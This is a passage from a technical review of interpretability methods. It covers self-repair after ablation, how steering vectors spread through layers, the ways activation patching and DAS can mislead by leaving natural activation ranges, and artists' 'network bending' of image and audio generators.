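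The lines are averages over about 500 pairs of statements per model, so a backup could still switch on abruptly in each pair. If it did so at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly, the average would rise in a straight line even though no single response did. The lines are therefore compatible with Rushing and Nanda's finding of great variation between individual words. Dose curves for single pairs would show whether backups switch on abruptly.

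The word "counterweight" also covers both contributing less when the core's signal is stronger and opposing the answer in the intact model. A negative γ indicates only the first, and the gradual backup in the table has a negative γ too. A component opposes the answer in the intact model if own + γ, its contribution at a dose of 1, is negative. This sum is clearly negative for the Gemma neuron, but Ahmad and colleagues describe some of the other components as inert in the intact model.

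Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to the name task in GPT-2 and found that seven of the ten heads within reach of the edit followed the law, all with a negative γ. Five of the seven are backup name movers. The strongest coupling, −0.89, belongs to a head that earlier researchers had already identified as suppressing names the model is about to predict. The next strongest is −0.13. Gong and colleagues found the backup name movers by looking for heads whose removal matters more once the name movers are gone. Removing a true counterweight would then matter less, so the backups are probably closer to gradual backups than to counterweights. They respond in proportion, as Ahmad and colleagues say, but they also do work that they weren't doing before.

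In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name and measured the repair as the difference between the expected and the measured loss. They split it into three parts: weaker suppression, changes in what all other components contribute, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which weaker suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51, and normalisation about 0.14.

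The 0.51 is an upper limit on how much other components took over, because it also includes the effect of any neurons that stopped erasing. Rushing and Nanda found erasure neurons in MLPs, and the figure covers all the MLPs. Even so, when Gupta and colleagues kept selected backup heads from changing, the loss grew in all six Pythia models they tested.

They also suggest that models contain counterweights because the later suppression may correct an overshoot in the middle layers. In the four smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did. The two largest models showed no overshoot and little suppression. During training, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it. If the idea is right, models have counterweights to adjust their confidence on ordinary text, and repair after an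 ablation is a side effect.

### Small changes that disappear and larger ones that don't

Researchers also add signals to a layer, and the same question arises of whether later layers pass the change on. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the residual stream gradually from one state to another. They saved the stream after the first layer at the last word of two prompts, A and B, and ran the rest of the model from

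A + α(B − A)

with 50 values of α between 0 and 1. They then measured how far the final state had moved from its starting point.

For unrelated prompts, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped near the middle, then hardly changed again. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended with "very" and the other with "in". The later layers produced nearly the same result throughout a region around each of the two natural states, and the boundary between the regions was sharp. In a model with random weights, the final state changed at an almost constant rate instead. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models.

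The pattern appeared in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and in several other families, but not in Gemma. It was smoother when the edit came after layer 7. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, a related paper from the same year, mentions the hypothesis that such regions help correct errors, because small disturbances inside one would have little effect on the output.

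An edit that is merely too weak can look useless if it stays inside a stable region. If the boundary lies at α = 0.5, an edit at 0.3 does almost nothing and one at 0.6 changes the answer. Someone who tests only up to 0.3 might conclude that the direction doesn't matter. Stable regions also limit how far the straight lines in the dose experiments can generalise. Those experiments changed one or two neurons in the middle of the network, while Janiak and colleagues replaced the first layer's entire output at one position.

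### How an added vector changes from layer to layer

The skip connections carry a steering vector forward, and each later layer also responds to it. If the change entering a layer is δ and the layer adds a response u, the squared size of the new change is

‖δ + u‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖u‖² + 2δ·u

Suppose δ has length 1 and u has length 0.5. The change grows to 1.5 if they point the same way, shrinks to 0.5 if they point in opposite directions, and grows slightly to about 1.12 and turns if they are at right angles. According to *Chaos in reason* (2026), attention layers and MLPs usually expand the change, normalisation steps contract it, and skip connections preserve the part that normalisation removes.

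In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) followed steering vectors through two models. They used reinforcement learning to train each vector to improve the model's answers to maths problems, and inserted it at a single layer. As with ROME's edited facts, many layers worked about equally well.

At the layer after the insertion, the vector had shifted the stream in nearly the same direction for every word, with a cosine similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). The later layers then made the shifts vary more from word to word, though in Qwen2.5-Math-7B the similarity stayed above 0.3, and made them more alike again near the output.

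The layer where a vector was added affected its path through the network much more than the final result. When a vector was added at an early layer, the shift it caused in a later layer was almost at right angles to the vector that Sinii and colleagues had trained for that later layer. But at the end of the network, the average shifts from all the insertion points except the last layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another.

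A vector at the last layer worked much more simply. In the Qwen model, it mostly made the answer begin with "To". Adding that word to the unedited model's prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. We may therefore learn little about the reasoning in earlier layers from a successful edit at the end of a network.

Other vectors seem to fade in later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports an attempt to make a model's internal state happier. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations) detected the change at the edited layer, but probes a few layers later did not, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Editing a range of layers made the change last to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, but the results of Sinii and colleagues suggest that the change may instead have rotated into a direction the later probes don't measure.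 Comparing the full activations with and without the edit would show whether the change had shrunk or only rotated.

Some vectors may fail to affect the output because they are added at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a classifier can detect in earlier layers but steering can change only in late ones, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. At that layer, the vector lines up with the weights that produce the word scores. For other behaviours, such as refusing a request, adding a vector in the middle of the network works.

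Adding a vector to one layer can even push a model towards the opposite of the intended behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that this happened at most layers on three of four tasks, using vectors made in the usual way, from differences between average activations. It traces the problem to directions in which later layers respond strongly, but in ways that vary erratically from one input to another. Removing those directions from the vectors improved the written answers in all 25 conditions tested.

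How an edit will change later layers is still hard to predict. One approach replaces the MLPs with features that people can interpret, adds a fixed correction so that the substitute matches the real model on one prompt, and makes the same edit in both. In tests on an 18-layer model, the predicted and measured changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the edit, but the errors compounded over the following layers. The predicted size of the change became inaccurate faster than its predicted direction, perhaps because the substitute keeps the normalisation fixed while the real model recalculates it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calls it an open question how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a change.

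### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Each time a language model runs, it takes in the text written so far, which gives it another way to recover from an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while strengthening an unrelated feature at every word. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly correct explanation.

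Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of answers from this model and in fewer than 1% from four smaller ones. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Recovery also required a moderate edit, because weak edits had little effect and strong ones produced repetitive nonsense.

Much of the correction seems to depend on the written text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Steering therefore makes recovery harder, and the model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting an edit. The text doesn't explain all of the correction, though, because after a restart the steered model stayed on topic better than when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

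McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features associated with self-correction, and switching them off reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Most recoveries therefore don't depend on these features, or other features can replace them.

### When removing a component changes little

If removing a component hardly changes the output, the component isn't necessary on the inputs tested. It may still contribute a lot in the intact model, depending on what kind of compensation follows its removal.

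With a true counterweight, the small change from ablation is a fair measure of the component's net influence. In the worked example, the component adds 2 and triggers an opposing −1, so removing it lowers the score by 1. The direct effect of 2 would overstate its influence. With a backup, ablation understates the component's role, because the component produces the whole effect in the intact model without the backup's help. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation could help here, since they deal with cases in which one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence.

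The results of Gupta and colleagues show how wrong the simple inference can be. They removed name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models, and the removed heads' total contribution was similar in each. They then repeated the removal while holding selected later heads, both suppressors and backups, at their normal outputs. The table shows how far the margin between the right and wrong names fell, in logits.

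| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Loss when later heads can respond | Loss when selected later heads are held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Removing the heads did substantial damage when later heads were prevented from responding, but slightly improved the margin in the three smallest models when later heads could respond. The second result alone might suggest that the removed heads were useless or even harmful. Preventing later heads from responding is also an artificial edit and can cause additional harm, which may be why the loss in the 2.8-billion-parameter model is twice the contribution removed.

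Ablation is still useful despite compensation. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers mapping a circuit usually need to know only whether a component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them, although it can hide one of borderline importance. Removing suspected backup components at the same time, or testing intermediate strengths of ablation, can reveal some of what a single ablation misses.

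The table also shows that a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend when they stored the retrieval heads' weights at lower precision, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output was 55% in the smallest model and 91% in the largest.

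## Edits that put a network in states it does not reach by itself

Holding some attention heads at their normal outputs while removing others may combine activations that no ordinary input produces together. Patching and steering can do the same, and some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues asked how often edits push a network outside its natural range (the activation patterns it reaches on ordinary inputs) and whether this harms explanations based on those edits.

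### Why exchanging one activation can leave the natural range

Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge. Patching the first activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), whose distance from the centre is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Each value occurs in natural states, but the combination lies outside the disc.

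Most patches in this example are less extreme. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, a patch between two randomly chosen states lands outside the disc just under 10% of the time. The proof therefore shows that some patches must leave the natural range, but not that a typical patch goes far outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that patching between states in a set never produces a state outside it if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its activations take. If the set contains every combination, a patch cannot produce a new one. Conversely, if no patch leads out of the set, every combination must be in it, because one can build any combination by starting from a state with the right first value, patching in the right second value from another state, and so on.

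Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. A square standing on one corner fails because two of its corners can be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the patch again gives (1, 1). In a box, each activation is a module by itself, in the sense used for the hybrid faces. When researchers exchange a whole group of channels, only the group has to be a module.

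### How far three common methods go

Grant and colleagues measured three methods in language models. One, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, as steering does. Another replaces a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, with no features changed, so any shift comes from the autoencoder's own errors.

The third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses, such as that it stores the order of two names as a yes-or-no variable. Gradient descent then looks for directions in a layer that behave like this variable. For one direction v of length 1, the edit is

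h_new = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

where h_source and h_target are the layer's activations on two inputs. The edit gives the target the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the edited states would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They also compared each state with its nearest natural neighbours and with a flat surface fitted through those neighbours. They stress that these distances don't invalidate the methods, since a network can be in an unusual state and still compute the answer in the usual way.

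### Differences that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range harmless if it does not affect the later computation. One example is the change mentioned earlier, which the next weight matrix multiplies to zero. Another is a change to the size of a number b when later layers use only its sign. Suppose b is naturally 1 when another number a is small and 3 when a is large. Patching b = 1 into a run where a is large creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because b is still positive.

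Whether it is harmless to put a network in a state it does not reach by itself also depends on what the researcher is claiming. An edit can leave a matrix product unchanged but alter the individual terms that add up to it, which could mislead someone who wants to know what one connection does. To show that a direction has no effect, a researcher has to edit it.

### The right answer by the wrong route

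Departures are pernicious, in the terms of Grant and colleagues, when they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs but affects the edited output. In one of their synthetic examples, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B using four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three later units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

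The answer is A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds this vector to each B state.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
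| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first works only through u₃, which is inactive in all four natural states. The second works through u₁, which also responds to a natural A. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as successes and might conclude that the vector carries the network's own signal for A.

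Moving the first edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network's answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the edit worked only because it left the natural range. But this point is the average of the two natural A states, not a natural state itself, and the network doesn't classify it as A.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Suppose the network has a third class, C, with the score u₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. The score for A is u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, the score for B is always 0.25, and ties go to the earlier letter. After the edit to the first B state, A wins when c = 0. When c = 0.9, C wins with a score of 0.4, but it would score −0.1 without the edit. Someone who tested the edit only with small values of c would miss this, and Grant and colleagues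 note that testing every context is infeasible.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a second goal to DAS training. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the variable values the edited state should have. Training then favors directions whose swaps give the right answer and produce states close to this average.

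In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the new goal reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. When a modified version was tested on a synthetic ten-class task, using the new goal alone, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. Directions trained on one set of classes also transferred better to another set. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

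The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, and the language-model task had so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate more. The method also pulls every edit towards the natural states, whether or not the departure from them was harmful. The averages are imperfect targets too, as the average A state shows. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

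### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that DAS can find variables the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so only the third passes x to the output.

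Suppose someone swaps the value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Swapping along the third unit gives an output of 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, produces the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit.

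Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

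| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part lies in directions that the next weight matrix multiplies to zero. In the residual stream, it lies in directions that don't affect where the name movers attend. Removing this part takes away most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues found effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they consider it implausible that all of these MLPs take part in the task. This would also explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that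 doesn't store it.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that natural activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good description of those activations will often include such directions. They show that even the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, fails the test. Removing its disconnected part leaves 20% of the swap's effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

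Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and that figure depends on whether one then stretches it back to length 1. Wu and colleagues leave it short in this calculation. The same arithmetic gives the other outputs in this table.

| Direction | Whole direction | Disconnected part removed, left short | Disconnected part removed, stretched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
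| First two units combined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The test doesn't separate the good direction from the bad one in either version, because the toy has one output and so only one direction that matters. This supports the objection for the toy. In GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs, the test does distinguish between the two places.

Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS found nothing misleading in the MLP. Its swaps changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while DAS routinely reaches much higher accuracy where there is real structure, such as about 85% in one of their own studies. They add that a large relative drop in preference may not change the answer. If an edit lowers the probability of one name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half, but the model still chooses that name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in the original paper by arguing that circuits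 often spread a signal over several components, so three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is h₁ − h₂ plus the average of h₃ and h₄. Because h₁ always equals h₂, the two have no net effect, but patching one alone can reverse the answer. On this reading, the swap in GPT-2 reveals a real part of the network whose signals normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation in so many MLPs unlikely, and the success with random weights supports their view. Both sides accept the measurements and agree that the direction in the residual stream is a good one.

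### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally looks for variables stored as linear directions, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, does not require a network to store them that way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task can always be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

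The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has some state leading to every possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers. It also assumes that all possible inputs can be listed, as they can for text. An unrestricted mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would output after a swap, and selects a state that makes the network produce that output.

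Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. Flexible ones reached 100% interchange accuracy on a version of the name task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As the language model was trained, the mapping needed for a good match became simpler, but straight directions came close only in the fully trained model. The existence proof is a case of extreme overfitting and doesn't show that a mapping learned from limited data will work on new examples. But it means that a perfect score has little value unless researchers limit the mapping, and any limit assumes something about how networks store information.

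The defence of limiting the permitted mappings is that the limits are part of the theory. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the choice of permitted mappings as part of the question of what it means to implement an algorithm. They point out that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. That makes linear directions a reasonable default.

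However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that straight directions can mislead too. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, with no connections to later layers. In an example with invented numbers, another direction is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, and determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". A sentence about one man has the state (−1, −0.5), and one about one woman has (1, −0.5). Replacing the man's value along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the woman's gives (0, 0.5). The second number is now the one for plural, so the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on later layers.

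The number direction is active on ordinary inputs, unlike the dormant unit in the copying network, and its edited value is normal. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS finds such parasite features in real models on verb agreement and two-digit addition when it uses linear mappings slightly more flexible than its usual rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under edits is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

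### Looking for hidden pathways in language models

In a real network, nobody knows which successful edits worked through the route the network normally uses. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. To see whether an edit had relied on a planted pathway, Liu and Chen switched that pathway off and checked whether the answer changed back.

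Distance from the natural states did not identify the edits that had succeeded by a wrong route. On a task about "he" and "she", a randomly chosen wrong-route success was farther from the natural states than a randomly chosen genuine one in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, using two distance measures from the kind of analysis Grant and colleagues did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a wrong route, while the usual route often needs a larger one.

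This is a problem for tools that rely on distance, such as the software library *reward-lens* (2026), which looks for harmful patches only among those that land far from the usual activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a different check, comparing edits at the position of interest with edits at the next position. Both moved the activations about equally far, but only the first markedly changed the confidence the model expressed. This rules out general disruption as the cause, but not a specific hidden pathway.

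Liu and Chen's own test holds each neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test worked well for pathways that pushed single neurons outside their range, but it was much less reliable when the neurons had normal values in an unusual combination.

DAS tended to use the planted pathways. When these pathways were present during DAS's training and visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while overall success fell by several percentage points. When the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty made false successes on the pronoun task rarer but didn't eliminate them. The remaining successes still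 came almost entirely from the planted pathways.

The results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied heavily on later neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a form of DAS restricted to exclude the main directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successful edits on verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons. The test would have missed nearly all pathways made of normal values in unusual combinations, so their frequency is unknown.

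### From "can cause" to "normally causes"

A successful edit shows that changing these activations in this way can cause the output. This is true even if the edit works through a hidden pathway, and someone who only wants to control a model may not care which pathway it uses. The claim still needs a stated range of inputs and edits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a patching score is an average over a chosen population of tests, so it supports a claim about similar inputs and edits.

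To claim that the activations normally cause the output, one must also show that they do so on ordinary runs. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream comes close to meeting this standard. The value along it differs clearly between the two orders of names, the earlier heads that signal which name not to predict write to it, and it is close to the direction to which the name movers are most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78). The parasite feature would fail this test because no later component reads the gender neuron.

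Another useful test is to remove the signal from ordinary runs, preferably by amounts within its natural range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls for evidence that restoring a state brings a behaviour back, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, and that both effects hold on new examples. However, backup components in the network can compensate for the ablation and hide its effect.

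*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding edits does not necessarily show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Researchers need a separate argument to assign a variable to particular activations.

Effects measured one at a time may also fail to add up. Suppose the output of head B normally equals that of head A, and both are 1. If the final score is b, patching either head alone gives the same results as if the score were

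b + (a − 1)(b − a)

because the extra term is zero whenever a = 1 or b = a. Setting a to 0 and b to 2 separates the two formulas, which then give 2 and 0. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ran this kind of double edit on the name task in GPT-2 small. They changed an earlier head and measured whether a name mover's effect on the score stayed the same when they held its output fixed. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication with 24 new prompts agreed. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, but for this pair of heads it supports reusing an effect measured in one edit to predict the result of another.

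## Artists and designers who edit hidden layers

Researchers who want to explain a network try to avoid edits that push it outside its normal range. Some artists want such edits, because an unedited model mostly produces pictures like those it learned from. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of ways to make generative models depart from their training data, includes a method called network bending. The name echoes circuit bending, in which musicians rewire electronic toys and synthesisers to get unexpected sounds.

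### Inserting a transformation between two layers

In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) insert a function T between two layers of a trained model. The picture is then f(T(r)) instead of f(r), where r is the earlier layer's output and f stands for all the later layers. The weights stay the same, but T affects every picture the model makes until someone removes T.

They treat each channel's grid of activations as a small greyscale picture and offer three kinds of transformation.

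| Kind | What it does to a channel |
| --- | --- |
| Numerical | Sets each activation x to 0, to 1 − x or to a multiple of x, or replaces it with 1 above a threshold and 0 below |
| Geometric | Mirrors, shifts, scales or rotates the grid |
| Morphological | Shrinks the bright areas (erosion) or enlarges them (dilation) |

Users can apply a transformation to all channels in a layer, a random share of them, or a chosen group. Groups are useful because many layers of StyleGAN2 have 512 channels, and changing just one rarely has a noticeable effect.

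To group channels, Broad and colleagues train a small network for each layer to recognise which channel an activation grid came from. The network must first compress the grid into ten numbers, so channels that are active in similar places get similar numbers. A standard clustering method then sorts the channels into three to five groups per layer. The procedure needs no labels, so artists can use it on models they have trained on their own collections.

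Besserve and colleagues grouped channels by their effect on the picture, while this method groups them by where they are active. A channel can be active at the eyes without producing them, so someone still has to edit the group to learn what it does. In the face model, ablating one group in layer 5 removed the eyes, and the later layers filled the gap with skin. The video piece *Disembodied Gaze* does the opposite, ablating every group in that layer except the one for eyes. The eyes still look perfect, but a texture resembling hair and skin surrounds them. The eye channels therefore don't need the rest of layer 5 to produce an eye, although the later layers still receive the face's code w, which may supply some of the missing information.

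### The same transformation at different depths

Broad and colleagues rotated all the channels of a layer by 45 degrees, then repeated the edit at other layers. They also applied scaling, thresholding and dilation at different layers. The results of each edit varied drastically with the layer's depth.

For dilation, grid size explains part of the difference. Enlarging bright areas by two grid positions extends them by a quarter of the picture's width on an 8 by 8 grid, but by only 0.2% on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid. Grid size can't explain the results for rotation, which turns everything by the same angle at any depth. Those results depend on what the later layers do with the rotated activations.

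A geometric edit carries over perfectly if

f(T(r)) = T(f(r))

which means that transforming the activations gives the same result as transforming the finished picture. This property is called equivariance. In an invented example without it, a row of four activations is 1 where there is an object, and the next layer adds a highlight to the object's left edge by computing max(0, activation − left neighbour).

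| Edit | Object | Highlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Mirror the row before the highlight layer | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mirror the finished result | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

If we mirror the row first, the object moves, but the light still falls on its left edge instead of the right, where it would fall in a mirrored picture. A real generator has many weights that depend on direction in this way, so an early edit can change the layout while later layers draw details in their usual orientation. Broad and colleagues report that the developers of StyleGAN3, who designed their model to be equivariant to shifts or rotations, used inserted transformations to develop and evaluate it.

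Artists can also use imperfect carry-over. For the series *Teratome*, random transformations at the earliest layers of StyleGAN2 disrupted the formation of a face. The resulting images have the photographic detail of portraits but impossible anatomy, because the later layers preserve the distorted layout and render it realistically instead of correcting it into an ordinary face.

### Bending sound

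Broad and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder on 3,461 music tracks to generate spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Rotation and scaling did not transfer meaningfully to sound, presumably because rotating a spectrogram mixes time and frequency. Numerical and morphological transformations worked well. Some groups of channels affected the sharp onsets of sounds, and others particular frequencies.

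Depth should matter here for the same reason as in images. A dilation of two grid positions covers a quarter of the clip's duration in the first layer and about 3% in the fourth.

The model can also process existing recordings. In one example, Broad and colleagues fed in a drum break and transformed a random quarter of the channels in layers 1, 2 and 4 and all the channels in layer 3. Each run picks different channels, so one set of instructions produces many variations for a musician to choose from.

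### What ablation can miss

In a model that generates images of churches, ablating one group of channels had little noticeable effect, but transforming the same group in a different way removed the trees and revealed the building behind them. Broad and colleagues conclude that ablation alone can't show what a group does, because the network is so redundant.

Suppose a tree appears whenever a + b is above 0.5, where a and b come from two groups of channels and are both normally 1. Ablating the first group sets a to 0, which leaves a sum of 1, so the tree stays. Multiplying a by −1 instead brings the sum to 0, and the tree disappears, revealing a connection that ablation missed. However, a may never be negative on an ordinary run, so this edit shows what the group can do to trees, which may differ from what it normally does.

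### Trained modules and adjustable functions

In network bending, the artist normally chooses a transformation and sees what happens. In *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending*, Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues (2023) train the transformation instead. They insert a small network after one layer of a GAN that generates butterflies, and adjust only this network until the pictures are close to a text prompt, as measured by CLIP. Training takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

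With prompts such as "Brutalist anime robot", the pictures took on new colours and textures, but the outline of a butterfly remained visible to varying degrees. The experiment doesn't show whether the outline passes through the inserted network from the earlier layers or the later layers redraw it.

Aldegheri and colleagues also gave some of the inserted networks the coordinates of each grid position, so that these networks could produce different content on the left and right, but the prompt "French flag" still did not produce three vertical stripes. The later layers may be unable to draw such a layout, but the short training may also have failed to find it, or CLIP may have scored the image highly for its colours alone.

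Pavlov (2025), in *Controlling the image generation process with parametric activation functions*, changes a different part of the network. An activation function is the simple rule that a layer applies to each number after its main arithmetic, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Pavlov's interface lets users replace it with an adjustable rule, for example

a · max(0, x) + b

where sliders control a and b. Raising b to 0.5 adds 0.5 everywhere, including places where the channel was inactive, and all later layers then work from the changed numbers.

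In StyleGAN2, changing these functions in the early layers of the generator altered the structure and style of a face, while changing them in later layers mostly altered the overall colour. Small adjustments had small effects, but the effects of large ones were unpredictable. Edits to BigGAN produced less variety. Polynomial functions were extremely sensitive to their settings and gave poor results when used in more than two layers.

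The sliders don't correspond to particular features, so Pavlov describes the process as largely trial and error, better suited to exploring than to making a planned picture. Pavlov suggests that non-experts could use it to learn which parts of the network matter, but says a user study is needed to confirm this.

### Bending diffusion models

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, distinguishes models in which a compact latent code alone determines the picture from models in which many layers jointly determine it. Diffusion models are the second kind, which gives artists another reason to work with their hidden layers.

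Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025), in *Explainability-in-Action*, added bending tools to ComfyUI, a program in which people build image generators by connecting boxes on a screen. Users can pick a layer of the U-Net from a list, insert a transformation there, and view the layer's activations. The transformation applies at every denoising step that follows. Users can also bend the text embedding (the numbers that represent the prompt) or the network that turns the final result into pixels.

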